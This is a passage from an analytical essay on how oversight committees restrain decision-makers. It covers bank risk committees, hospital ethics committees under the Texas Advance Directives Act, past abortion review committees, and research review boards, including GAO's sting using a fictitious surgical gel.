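Wishnick argues that it approved a gamble on the shareholders' behalf. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $102 million, so its shareholders' stake is worth $2 million. A risky plan has an even chance of leaving the assets worth $112 million or $85 million. The plan loses $3.5 million on average, but the shareholders would end up with either $12 million or nothing, an average of $6 million. If the plan failed, the depositors or their insurer would lose $15 million. Shareholders in a weak bank can therefore gain from a bet that loses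 money on average.

The directors may instead have expected interest rates to fall, or trusted managers who told them the old limit was badly designed. But the warnings had reached them, so better reporting alone would probably not have saved the bank.

### Whom the committee should protect

Silicon Valley Bank's committee may even have complied with the Federal Reserve's rules. Wishnick points out that the rules mostly prescribe procedures, such as reviewing policies, receiving reports and keeping records. Except on the risk of running out of cash, they do not require the committee to put the bank's safety first. Each committee also has a charter that sets out its duties. At ten of the 16 largest banks, the charter does not mention the bank's safety or the stability of the financial system as a goal. JPMorgan's does, and it forbids the committee to put the parent company's interests ahead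 of those of its banks in a way that endangers the banks.

Wishnick finds the same problem in the choice of members. The independence test separates the chair from the bank's managers but not from its shareholders' appetite for risk. Experts may not help either, because risk managers have come to see their job as taking the risks that are best for shareholders. This weakens Stulz and colleagues' case for expertise, because the Sharpe ratio they use measures a reward to shareholders. Their finding on bad loans is more relevant to the public, which may have to pay when loans fail.

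Pay also ties members to shareholders. In 2023, each JPMorgan director earned $100,000 in cash and $250,000 in shares, and risk committee members received another $15,000 in cash. At all the largest banks Wishnick examined, risk committee members received their basic pay in the same mix of cash and shares as other directors. A director who owns many shares gains from a successful gamble, while others bear part of the loss from a failed one.

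Members also have little reason to fear punishment. The Federal Reserve has acted against Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse's new owner, UBS, over failures of risk oversight. Its orders against Citigroup and Deutsche Bank concentrated on procedures, and in the Credit Suisse case it penalized the company and not the individuals responsible. It took no action against Silicon Valley Bank or its directors over the risk committee's oversight.

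Wishnick proposes that the Federal Reserve require charters to put a bank's safety first, even when this hurts shareholders. The Federal Reserve could also reduce the share of directors' pay that comes in stock, or delay payment until the bank has stayed sound for some years. Committee members could have a duty to report dangers to government bank supervisors, and face penalties for knowingly approving a gamble like Silicon Valley Bank's.

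Wishnick acknowledges that these changes would have drawbacks. The threat of penalties could deter qualified people from joining and make it harder for directors and managers to work together. A duty to report concerns to supervisors could lead managers to tell the committee less, for much the same reason that a chief executive may withhold information from a tough board. The Federal Reserve also has limited staff and political capital, and might achieve more by using them elsewhere.

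Many scholars would rather regulate banks from outside, for example by making them hold more capital, so that shareholders bear more of any loss. Wishnick replies that such rules are also unreliable. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve focused mainly on raising capital requirements, then retreated when the banks campaigned against the increase. It may be better to have several imperfect safeguards than to rely on one.

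Nobody has tested whether changing a committee's charter or its members' pay would change how it behaves. Comparing the six large banks whose charters mention safety or soundness with the other ten would not settle the question, because banks that were already careful may be more likely to include those words. New duties would also compete for time with the regulatory work that already fills half of many committees' meetings, unless the Federal Reserve dropped some of its procedural demands in exchange.

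## Advice and binding rulings: hospital ethics committees

A bank's risk committee can refuse to approve a policy, even if it seldom does. Most American hospital ethics committees can only advise, and the doctor in charge may ignore them. In Texas, however, if the committee agrees with a doctor that life support is inappropriate, the hospital may eventually end the treatment over the family's objection, with legal immunity for doing so.

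### Who gives the advice

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 462 took part. It estimates that 86% of American hospitals have an ethics consultation service, a person or group that helps settle conflicts or doubts about values in a patient's care. The median service handled three cases in the previous year, and 14% of services handled none. At hospitals with 500 or more beds, the median was 32.

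A small team usually handled cases in 65% of hospitals with an active ethics consultation service, a single consultant in 19%, and the full committee in 16%. Doctors made up 24% of the people who gave consultations and nurses 23%, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators at about 10% each. Lay people made up 4%, and people described as ethicists 2%. Most advisers were therefore likely to be colleagues of the doctor whose plan they discussed, though about a quarter of services covered more than one hospital. Only 8% of advisers had a degree or fellowship in bioethics.

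At every hospital in the survey, anyone involved in a case may ask for a consultation. Only 2% of services need permission from the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient, so a doctor usually can't keep a case away from the service. Most requests come from staff, and patients and families never ask for a consultation at 56% of the hospitals surveyed. They may not know that they can. Before a consultation, 55% of services must notify the attending physician, but only 25% must notify the patient or the person who decides on the patient's behalf.

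Suppose a nurse calls the hospital's ethics service about a man who has spent three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke. His doctors want to stop and keep him comfortable, while his daughter wants them to continue. Orr and Shelton (2009), in *A Process and Format for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, describe a consultant who works with the medical team towards an outcome everyone can accept. The consultant will almost certainly read the man's chart and talk to the staff. A private talk with the family is less likely, since 70% of services often or always have one, compared with 91% for staff. The consultant recommends a single course of action in about 46% of cases and a range of acceptable ones in about 50%. In four out of five cases, a note of the consultation goes into the medical record, so a doctor who rejects the advice leaves a record of doing so.

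Fox and colleagues repeated 16 questions from a 2000 survey, none of which covered whether doctors followed the advice. Few hospitals are likely to know, since only 19% had a formal process for evaluating their ethics service, down from 28% in the earlier survey.

### Two trials in intensive care

*Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (Nanavaty, 2003) summarizes a randomized trial of ethics consultation that Schneiderman and colleagues ran at seven intensive care units. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment had caused, or was about to cause, a conflict over values among the staff, within the family or between the two. The researchers enrolled 551 such patients and randomly assigned 278 to be offered a consultation. The other 273 received usual care, though any member of their medical team could still request a consultation.

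The consultants had no power to decide anything. They set out the medical facts and what they knew of the patient's wishes, offered options, and helped the two sides carry out an agreement or find a way to settle their disagreement. The treating doctor could refuse to allow the consultation.

Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days in hospital (8.7 versus 11.6), 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Schneiderman and colleagues regarded life support for patients who died before discharge as probably non-beneficial, so they concluded that consultation had reduced non-beneficial treatment. Consultation did not significantly change the number of deaths. Staff and relatives were generally satisfied and did not feel that the consultant had pushed them into a decision.

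Many patients' care did not match their random assignment. In the consultation group, 211 of 278 patients (76%) had a consultation, compared with 77 of 273 (28%) in the other group, a gap of 48 percentage points. If the gap was the same among patients who died, and the offer affected the stay only by leading to a consultation, then a consultation shortened the stay by about six days (2.95 ÷ 0.48).

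A more serious difficulty is that about 63% of the consultation group died, compared with 58% of the others. Nanavaty points out that a larger trial might have found this difference significant. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points fewer deaths to 13 points more. The trial also randomized who was offered a consultation, but its main results cover only the patients who died, and they were not a random subset. If a consultation persuaded a family to end treatment for someone who would otherwise have recovered, that patient's early death would lower the average stay and be counted as a reduction in useless treatment. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

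A later trial found no benefit. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues studied 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at one San Francisco hospital. For 174 of them, a trained ethicist joined the case without waiting for a dispute and looked for open or hidden conflicts. Among patients who died, the average stay was 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without, and time in intensive care was 11 days in both groups. Days on a ventilator, costs, and patient and staff satisfaction did not differ significantly either.

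Only 108 of these patients died, so the comparison could easily have missed a reduction of two or three days, but the differences did not point toward one. The two trials' results more likely differ because the first enrolled patients with a conflict that nurses had already noticed, while the second enrolled everyone who stayed long enough, and an adviser can do little where nobody disagrees. The San Francisco doctors may also have applied what they learned from the ethicist to patients in the comparison group.

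Together the trials suggest that advice can change a decision when people are already in dispute and want to resolve it. They are weaker evidence that advice restrains doctors. The law professor Pope (2016) explains in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* that in a typical dispute over life support, the doctor wants to stop treatment and the family wants to continue. Shorter treatment therefore usually means that the family gave way. Some of the conflicts in the first trial were among the staff, so some doctors may also have changed their plans, but the published totals don't separate these cases from the others.

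In research described in *High intensity end of life care remains the default at hospitals*, clinicians reported that administrators and ethics committees sometimes undermined their attempts to scale back treatment they thought useless. Even when a committee sides with the doctor, its advice may have no effect if the family keeps insisting on treatment. Pope writes that doctors without legal protection generally keep providing treatment they consider inappropriate, and even cruel, because they fear being held responsible for a death without consent.

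### The Texas procedure

The Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999 offers doctors that protection. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) sets out the current steps. They apply to patients who cannot make or communicate decisions, so a relative usually speaks for the patient.

When an attending physician refuses a treatment that the patient asked for in advance, or that a relative is asking for now, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal. During the review, life support continues and the physician may not sit on the committee.

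The relative must receive at least seven days' written notice of the meeting and may attend to argue for the treatment, along with close family and up to four other people, who may include a lawyer or an outside doctor. The committee then deliberates in private, without the family or the treating clinicians. It considers whether the treatment would merely prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, depart from accepted medical practice or contradict the patient's documented wishes. It may not judge the patient's quality of life.

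If the committee agrees with the physician, the family receives a written explanation, and the hospital must help look for another doctor or hospital willing to continue treatment. If a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube into the stomach would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, the first hospital must perform that operation before the waiting period starts, provided it is medically suitable and the relative consents.

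After 25 days, the physician and hospital no longer have to provide life support. They must still relieve pain, and in most cases must continue artificial food and fluids. A court can extend the 25 days only if it reasonably expects that more time will be enough to find a doctor or hospital willing to provide life support. The hospital can skip the committee meeting and the wait if the patient leaves and returns to the same hospital within six months, and the attending physician and one doctor from the committee record that the patient has not improved.

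In 2023 the legislature amended the Act to extend the waiting period from ten days to twenty-five. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 3162*, virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions had been unhappy with the old law, and the bill followed hundreds of hours of negotiation between doctors, hospitals and patients' representatives. The extra time may matter more than anything the committee does, because many patients die or move during the wait.

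The committee's power over doctors is its control of the Act's clear immunity from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline. If the committee sides with the physician, the hospital may end treatment but doesn't have to. A ruling for the family isn't a complete veto, since Pope notes that doctors may refuse treatment without using the procedure at all, as long as they allow a reasonable chance of transfer. Doctors who do so lose the immunity and would have to show instead that they met the accepted standard of care, which is hard to define in intensive care.

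### How often committees agreed with doctors

The Act did not require hospitals to report anything for its first 24 years, so the evidence comes from surveys and from hospitals that chose to publish. Of the case counts that Pope collected, only two can be matched with figures on how committees ruled. The larger is from a survey published in 2007, which received usable replies from 197 of 409 Texas hospitals. Forty hospitals supplied consistent figures, covering 256 cases between 1999 and 2004. Their committees agreed with the doctor that treatment was inappropriate in 178 of those cases (70%). The other is from Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital, where the committee agreed with the doctor in 30 of 34 cases (88%) between 2000 and 2013.

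| Hospitals | Period | Cases under the Act | Committee agreed with doctor | Hospital ended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in the 2007 survey | 1999–2004 | 256 | 178 | 33 |
| Memorial Hermann | 2000–2013 | 34 | 30 | 15 |
| Baylor University Medical Center | First 16 months of the Act | 5 | No count | 0 |
| 16 large hospitals | Two or five years each | 65 | No count | 27 |
| 202 in a hospital association survey | 2007–2012 | 30 | No count | About 10 |

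These committees went against the doctor far more often than the Israeli and Korean boards went against their managers. In the 2007 survey, up to 30% of cases ended without the committee's agreement, though some of those patients may have died or left before it ruled. A doctor on such a committee is a peer of the attending physician and risks less by disagreeing than a director who owes a seat to the chief executive. Hospital committees also see only disputes that nobody else could settle, while company boards approve many routine items.

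An agreement rate of 70% or 88%, like a refusal rate, means little on its own. If doctors invoke the Act only after weeks of talks and second opinions, an honest committee would agree with them in most cases. To test whether a committee judged honestly, researchers would need to give the same files to outside doctors and compare their answers with the committee's, which none of these studies did.

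Agreement often led to nothing further. In the 2007 survey, 78 patients were still alive and in dispute when the ten days ran out, and hospitals ended treatment for 33 of them. For the other 45 they continued, despite the committee's ruling. Eight patients had improved enough for doctors to reconsider, which is a reminder that a compulsory delay can correct a mistake that the committee missed. (The outcomes Pope reports from this survey add up to more than 256, so some patients may appear twice.)

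The Texas Hospital Association's figures suggest that hospitals rarely use the Act. Lunsford (2014), a vice president of the association, reported one case in 2010 and 21 in 2011. From the association's survey of 2007 to 2012, Pope estimates about fifteen cases a year statewide, five of which end with the hospital withdrawing treatment. But he doubts the figures, because other studies found much heavier use and the hospitals that replied may not be typical.

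Since 2023, hospitals have had to report each case to the state. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* requires them to state whether the committee met, whether the patient died or moved, and whether treatment ended after the 25 days, but not how the committee ruled. Every withdrawal after the 25 days implies a ruling for the doctor, so the reports could give a minimum number of such rulings, but they will not show rulings for the family.

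The first annual report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023 and records no cases. But hospitals have 180 days to report after notifying a family, so they could wait until 2024 to report even a case that began in September 2023. The report is therefore very weak evidence of how often hospitals used the Act.

### Can a hospital's staff judge its doctors?

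Pope objects that the Act lets the hospital's own people decide whether doctors can end life support without consent. He takes no position on whether doctors should be able to do so. In the 2007 survey, 56% of hospitals had a committee for these reviews that was separate from their ethics committee. Half of those committees had five members or fewer, most consisted entirely of doctors and administrators, and hardly any included someone from the community. Memorial Hermann's committee has a doctor as chair, three doctors chosen by the chief medical officer and three nurses chosen by the chief nursing officer.

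These members depend on the hospital for their income or their right to practise there, and long intensive care can cost a hospital a great deal. Pope compares them to the small-town American mayors who once tried people for alcohol offences and were paid partly from the fines. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that such a mayor could not be a fair judge. At one large Houston hospital, at least seven of the patients whose treatment ended had no insurance. In another Houston case, a woman suffered a brain injury after losing her breathing tube in a hospital's care, and the hospital began the process within days. Her benefits under Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had run out. Her lawyers argued that the hospital had a financial motive and that its committee should not rule before an independent investigation.

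Cases like these show a conflict of interest, but not that it changed a ruling. Uninsured patients might make up a large share of disputes for other reasons, such as arriving sicker or having nowhere else to go. A better test would compare the committee's rulings on insured and uninsured patients with similar illnesses. The new state reports include insurance status but not the rulings, so they can't be used for that comparison.

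The Act's defenders answer that its procedure exists mainly to produce agreement. The drafters wanted to encourage discussion and keep families and doctors out of court where possible, according to *Texas act formalizes ethics committee role in disputes* (2006). *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003), an early account, presents the Act as a fair procedure outside the courts. In *Medical futility in Texas*, a speaker who had served on five hospital ethics committees argued that most criticism of the Act rests on misconceptions. Kapottos and Youngner find in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law* that the Act seems to work constructively in the cases that reach review.

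The figures support the claim that most disputes end in agreement. The 16 large hospitals in the table had 974 disputes over futile treatment and took only 65 through the Act's procedure. At Baylor, families promptly agreed to end treatment in 29 of 36 cases after the Act took effect. Five cases went to review. In three of these, the families agreed after reading the committee's report, and in the other two, the patients died during the wait.

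But agreement was also the normal outcome at Baylor before the Act. In the previous twelve months the hospital had 14 such cases. Two ended when the patient died, and the rest ended with the family's consent. The main change was that the number of cases almost doubled, from 1.2 a month to 2.3. Perhaps doctors raised more disputes once they had a way to win them, or the hospital's ethics service was becoming better known.

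Pope adds that some families may agree only because they know what will happen if they refuse, which he calls the Act's "shadow effect". It resembles the anticipation effect among managers, but here the expected ruling restrains the family rather than the people whose decision is under review. Nobody has measured how many families would have refused without the Act, so the high rate of agreement is not enough to judge whether the process is fair.

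Transfer to another hospital lets some patients avoid a committee's ruling, but it is uncommon. It happened in 30 of the 256 cases in the 2007 survey, 4 of the 34 at Memorial Hermann and 6 of the 30 in the hospital association's survey. Other hospitals may refuse a patient who cannot pay, and the patient must pay for the move. This weakens the argument defenders can make that a committee was probably right if no other hospital will take the patient.

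Going to court helps families mainly by giving them more time. Several families have won temporary orders that kept treatment going, and some hospitals have agreed to wait when a hearing was near, but judges have refused many other requests. In one case, the court called the family's medical evidence irrelevant because the committee had already ruled. Pope proposes that judges check whether the hospital followed a fair procedure and had substantial evidence, without making the medical decision themselves. Judges already do this when a hospital takes away a doctor's right to practise there. He also favours outside committee members, who could fill a quarter of the seats or even all of them.

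The 2023 amendment improved the committees' procedure more than it changed who sits on them. It requires seven days' notice, though hospitals were already giving about eight on average in 2011, according to Lunsford. It does not require any member from outside the hospital, and courts still cannot overturn a ruling on its merits.

Kapottos and Youngner identify a different gap, in the committee's remit. The Act covers doctors who refuse to provide futile treatment but does not regulate doctors who recommend it. If a surgeon offers a hopeless operation and a desperate family accepts, the case never reaches the committee because no doctor has refused treatment.

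### Therapeutic abortion committees

In Texas, a ruling for the doctor also protects the hospital, so it's hard to distinguish loyalty to a colleague from loyalty to the institution. The two are easier to tell apart in an older kind of hospital committee, which reviewed proposed abortions. Before 1973, most American states allowed abortion only to save the woman's life or, in some, to protect her health. From the middle of the century, if a doctor thought a patient qualified, many hospitals required the doctor to put the case to a committee of other doctors on the staff.

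Many of these committees turned down colleagues' requests or kept the number of approvals low, and doctors learned not to submit cases that were likely to fail. Legal abortions in hospitals became rarer over the same period, though part of the decline came from better treatment of diseases such as tuberculosis, which had once made pregnancy more dangerous. In *Doe v. Bolton* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's requirement of committee approval, the same day it recognized a constitutional right to abortion.

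Fear of prosecution is an obvious explanation. A committee that approved abortions too freely could attract the police or cause a scandal. Refusing carried no such danger for the members, because the woman suffered the consequences. Prosecutors rarely pursued abortions that reputable hospitals performed openly, but even a small risk of losing their careers might have made doctors cautious. Members of the American committees may therefore have restrained their colleagues mainly to protect themselves and the hospital.

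Canada's 1969 abortion law is a partial test because it made approval much safer. An abortion was lawful if a committee of at least three doctors at an accredited or approved hospital certified that the pregnancy would or would likely endanger the woman's life or health. The hospital's board appointed the members, who could not include the doctor performing the abortion. Parliament did not define "health", so a committee could read it broadly. The committee's certificate protected the doctor who relied on it.

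Some Canadian committees approved nearly every request, while others took a narrow view of health or imposed conditions that were not in the law, such as the husband's consent. They all worked under the same criminal code, so the threat of prosecution cannot easily explain why they differed. If that fear alone had held doctors back, all the committees should have become generous. The members' moral and religious beliefs are a more likely reason for the differences, along with the hospital's reputation in its town and the views of the board that chose the members.

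Criminal law gave Canada's abortion committees their power over other doctors. A doctor who performed an abortion without a committee's certificate risked life imprisonment, so even doctors who disagreed with the committee had to obey it or send the patient elsewhere. No comparable law backs an American hospital's ethics consultant, whose advice a doctor can ignore.

The history is therefore evidence against the idea that doctors always defer to colleagues, but weaker evidence that they will defy the institution they work for. A hospital board that opposed abortion could appoint doctors who shared its view, whose refusals would then have carried out the board's wishes. The law also allowed boards not to appoint a committee, and many never did, so no doctor could lawfully perform an abortion at their hospitals and nobody had to refuse one. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the system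 in 1988, in *R. v. Morgentaler*, partly because of the delays and unequal access it had caused.

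## A required veto held by colleagues: research review committees

A doctor can ignore the advice of a hospital's ethics consultant but generally cannot start a trial of a new drug until a committee approves it. In American research, institutional review boards hold this veto over studies on people, and animal care and use committees hold it over studies on animals. Universities staff both kinds of committee largely with their own employees.

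Congress began requiring review boards in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for almost thirty years. This history appears in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### One seat for an outsider

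The law reserves only one seat on each committee for an outsider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), neither the outsider on a review board nor their immediate family may have ties to the institution. But GAO notes that the board can vote without this member if a majority is present, including a non-scientist. On a board of five, three employees could therefore hold a valid meeting, and two of them could approve a study.

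An animal committee can have as few as three members, one of them a veterinarian responsible for the institution's animals, according to the eCFR. On a larger committee, no more than three members may come from the same administrative unit, so one unit can still hold a majority on a committee of five. The outside member of an NIH committee must never have used laboratory animals, but the scientific director of each NIH institute appoints that institute's committee.

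At leading American institutions, animal researchers usually lead these committees and make up most of their members, so members often judge one another's experiments. Most of the other members are also employees of the institution. AAALAC International, which accredits animal research programmes, warns institutions in *Avoiding Conflicts of Interest in the Leadership and Composition of the IACUC/OB* to take particular care when the official responsible for the animal programme, or its chief veterinarian, chairs the committee.

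Regulators have asked for more outsiders where the subjects are least free to refuse. Under the eCFR's *Composition of Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, most members of a board that reviews research on prisoners must have no association with the prison, and one member must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative. But a board made up almost entirely of professors from the researcher's own university could meet this test, because the rule only requires independence from the prison.

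The main protection against favouritism is the rule that members must step aside when they have an interest in a study. On an animal committee, members who step aside also do not count toward the quorum. GAO's two examples of such an interest are consulting for the company that sponsors the study and having a close relationship with the researcher.

Members have not always followed the rule. GAO cites two surveys by Campbell and colleagues of review board members at academic institutions. In the later survey, published in 2015, 20% of the members who said they had conflicts did not always disclose them to the board, down from 45% in the 2005 survey. About a third did not always leave the room during the discussion, and a quarter had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. Members reported this themselves, so the true figures may be higher. The surveys do not show that a conflicted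 vote changed the outcome of any study.

### How the committees change research

Review boards rarely refuse a study outright but commonly ask for changes. National figures on either are hard to produce because the federal registry of review boards records how many studies each board reviews but not what the board decided. Even those counts are unreliable. GAO found that 96 organizations, with 301 boards in total, had each entered the same number for all their boards. One organization had added up the studies reviewed by its eight boards and entered the total for each board.

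*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), the record of a 2009 congressional hearing, includes figures for Coast IRB, a company that reviewed studies for a fee. Coast had given the committee records of 356 proposals over five years. By Representative Edward Markey's count, it had approved all of them, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count, saying that it probably covered only studies the company had later audited and that some audits had overturned an approval.

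As with company boards, a low refusal rate could mean either that a committee is weak or that researchers anticipate its objections. The animal research rules require some of this anticipation. A researcher planning a procedure that may cause more than slight pain must consult the veterinarian while designing it. If the veterinarian suggests a better painkiller and the researcher adopts it, the committee receives an improved proposal and has no reason to refuse it.

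Animal committees also have powers after a study begins. They must inspect the animal rooms every six months and review each continuing project at least every three years. Their inspection reports must include any minority views, so federal inspectors can read a dissenting member's objections. But the federal regulations in the eCFR generally forbid the committee to prescribe research methods or set standards for experimental design. A committee can insist on pain relief or question the number of animals, but it has less power over whether the experiment is worth doing.

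Some changes to research on people affect what happens to the participants, such as a lower dose, an extra blood test or the exclusion of patients with weak hearts. Others affect only the consent form, which tells people what they are agreeing to. A board can edit a form without studying the experiment closely. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009) cites a 1996 GAO finding that some boards spent only a minute or two on each review and often concentrated on the form. GAO's later report also describes university boards that try to improve a study's design. Neither source counts the changes of each kind.

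A change to a consent form can still matter a great deal. Between 2004 and 2009, a trial at 22 American sites compared higher and lower oxygen levels for premature babies. Doctors already used levels throughout this range. Babies given less oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. Federal inspectors later found that the review board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the lead site, had approved consent documents that did not adequately describe either risk. Fuller documents would not have changed the treatment in the trial, but some parents might have kept their babies out of it.

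### Whether a second committee would agree

If committees recognize bad proposals, two committees that read the same proposal should usually agree. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested this with 150 proposals from 50 animal committees. Each proposal's own committee reviewed it first, and then a committee at another institution did. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it.

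That last result is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose each committee refuses 10% of proposals and their decisions are unrelated. The first refuses 15 of the 150, and the second approves 13 or 14 of those 15 because it approves 90% of all proposals. With so few refusals, a study could also miss a moderate level of agreement. But if both committees had reliably applied the same standard, the second should have refused most of the 15.

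The second committees also tended to be harsher, according to a summary of the study printed beside the *Report of the UK Animal Procedures Committee for 2000*, though this did not fully explain the disagreement. The first committees worked with the researchers and the second did not, so the difference could mean that committees go easy on colleagues. The first committees may also have known things that the proposals left out, such as how skilled the surgeon was. And the second committees could refuse a proposal without consequence, because their decisions had no effect on any experiment.

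The quality of the proposals makes both explanations plausible. Reviewers judged 61% of them hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. A committee that knows the laboratory can fill in the gaps in a badly written proposal, but it may also approve work it should have sent back.

One committee's approval is weak evidence that an experiment is justified. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional animal care and use committees*, argue that journals and funders should treat it as proof only of compliance with the law. They recommend reviewers who are experts in the study's subject, fewer conflicts of interest and a search for non-animal methods whatever the species. Some of them belong to a group that campaigns against animal experiments, but their argument about the value of a single approval fits Plous and Herzog's results.

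### The fictitious gel

GAO tested boards that review research on people by inventing a dangerous study. Its investigators made up a company, a researcher and a gel to help women heal after surgery. Under the proposal, an assistant would pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen while her surgeon was out of the room. The proposal identified only 2.5% of the gel's contents. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's investigations panel said the investigators had modelled the proposal on a real study of a product that left the market after deaths and infections.

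The investigators sent the proposal to three commercial boards. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the proposal. Another asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record the surgical cuts, and for the timing and location of the tests. The investigators could not answer such questions convincingly and withdrew. Kutz told Congress that a member of one of these boards later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

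The third board, Coast, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level and then approved the study by seven votes to none. The investigators had falsely stated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel for sale, a claim Coast could have checked in a public database.

Five of Coast's seven members had medical training, so a lack of expertise does not explain the result well. One doctor who reviewed the study wondered whether the FDA had really cleared the gel, but told the other members that a lack of approval would not change his recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the whole proposal. In terms of the earlier formula, Coast failed partly at detection and partly at acting on a possible problem the doctor had noticed.

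Coast's members normally voted within 48 hours of receiving a proposal, and the company sent potential customers a coupon for a free review worth $1,300. Dueber said the members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. If so, they had no direct reason to please a customer, but they still worked to a timetable that helped the company sell its services.

One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often commercial boards make such mistakes, especially since GAO chose boards that seemed to require less paperwork than others. GAO did not test a university board, so the results cannot show whether a committee of the researcher's colleagues would have done better.

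### In-house and commercial boards

Commercial boards have since taken over much of the work. GAO calls them independent because they do not belong to an organization that conducts or sponsors research. They reviewed 25% of the drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only 2% of American review boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the increase by interrupting research at universities and hospitals.

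Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to commercial boards in 2021, or about 44% of all the drug research in the data. Both had grown by buying other boards with backing from private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit.

Government policy encouraged the shift. Federal officials said that an institution would not be liable if an outside board broke the federal rules in its review. Since 2020, they have also required a single board for most federally funded studies that span several institutions. This avoids duplicate work, but it removes a safeguard if boards are as inconsistent as Plous and Herzog's animal committees. If each board independently had a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of ten boards would notice it would be 89%.

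GAO interviewed six commercial boards and five in-house ones, too few to represent the rest. Not every board answered every question.

| | In-house boards | Commercial boards |
|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to first review | About 3 to 8 weeks (three boards) | About 1 week (four boards) |
| Time from submission to final approval | About 18 weeks (two boards) | About 3 weeks (two boards) |
| Routine visits to research sites | Four of five boards | Two of six boards |

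A fast review can still be careful. Commercial boards can pay their members and employ more staff, and some meet several times a week. University boards depend mainly on unpaid professors and doctors who have other work, and universities may also send a proposal through a separate scientific committee. Some of the 18 weeks is therefore waiting time, but some may be spent improving the study's design, which would be harder for a board with a three-week target.

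The site visits suggest that being close to the research matters more than who owns the board. The four in-house boards routinely visited studies at their own institutions, or had colleagues do so, even when nobody had complained. None of them made routine visits when they reviewed research for other institutions. Two commercial boards said they relied on the sponsor, which paid for the study, to watch the sites and report problems.

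### Who pays the board

A university's review board has an indirect financial conflict of interest, because the university receives grants for research on people and may own shares in a company whose drug its professors are testing. A commercial board gets its fee directly from the people who want approval. Its owner may also sell them advice on designing the trial, and its investors may own part of the company that makes the drug.

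Both kinds of board told GAO how they try to keep financial interests from influencing their decisions. Some universities do not let the executives who bring in research funding sit on the board. Commercial companies forbid members to own shares in the business and keep sales staff out of meetings. Federal rules do not require boards to manage these conflicts, and some experts told GAO there was no evidence that the recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions.

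A commercial board's members are less likely than university colleagues to know the researcher, or to need the researcher's vote on their own work. But the board depends on customers who can leave. A professor whose university insists on using its own board usually has to accept its decision, while a drug company that dislikes one commercial board can try another. If each board independently has a 70% chance of refusing a bad study, the chance that three boards all refuse it is only 34%, so a company willing to ask three times will probably get approval.

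Officials have disagreed about how often this happens. The government considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but dropped the idea in 2006 because it saw too little evidence of a problem. An FDA official told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in 2009 that companies often have legitimate reasons to approach several boards, such as starting a trial sooner. But Dueber, who ran a commercial board, had told the committee's staff that shopping for approval had been a problem for some time.

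GAO also found customers for an undemanding board. In its 2009 investigation, it advertised a fictitious board that promised "Fast Approval!" and had a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. Five real companies inquired, and a sixth sent in a study involving surgery. The sixth company's research coordinator later said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted it.

A commercial board also has reasons to be strict. It has many customers, so refusing one study may cost it little. Sponsors need an approval that regulators will trust, and a scandal can destroy the business. Coast agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies after the gel affair, and later closed. Two companies dominate the market, which could also make it easier to be strict, because a sponsor refused by one has fewer places to go. But each company also has more to lose if a large customer leaves for the other.

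Inspections offer the only comparison across many boards. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of the FDA's inspections of commercial boards found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 4% of all its inspections. The rate was highest, at 10%, for boards inside private organizations such as research foundations and businesses, so being in-house did not guarantee better compliance. These rates are weak evidence of how well boards judge research, because the most common problems in the FDA's letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

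Most of the experts GAO interviewed feared that the pursuit of profit or speed might make these review boards less attentive to harm, but some people praised the boards' well-trained staff. GAO had no measure of harm to participants under either kind of board. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023) went further than the GAO report it was describing, saying that private equity had made conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight worse.

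The FDA has since decided to inspect commercial boards at least once every five years. According to GAO's later updates, the FDA found that these boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. A fairer test of judgement would be to send the same mock proposals to university and commercial boards. GAO listed mock proposals among the methods the health department could consider. In 2023 and 2024 the department discussed with experts how to measure boards' effectiveness, but it did not adopt a new method.

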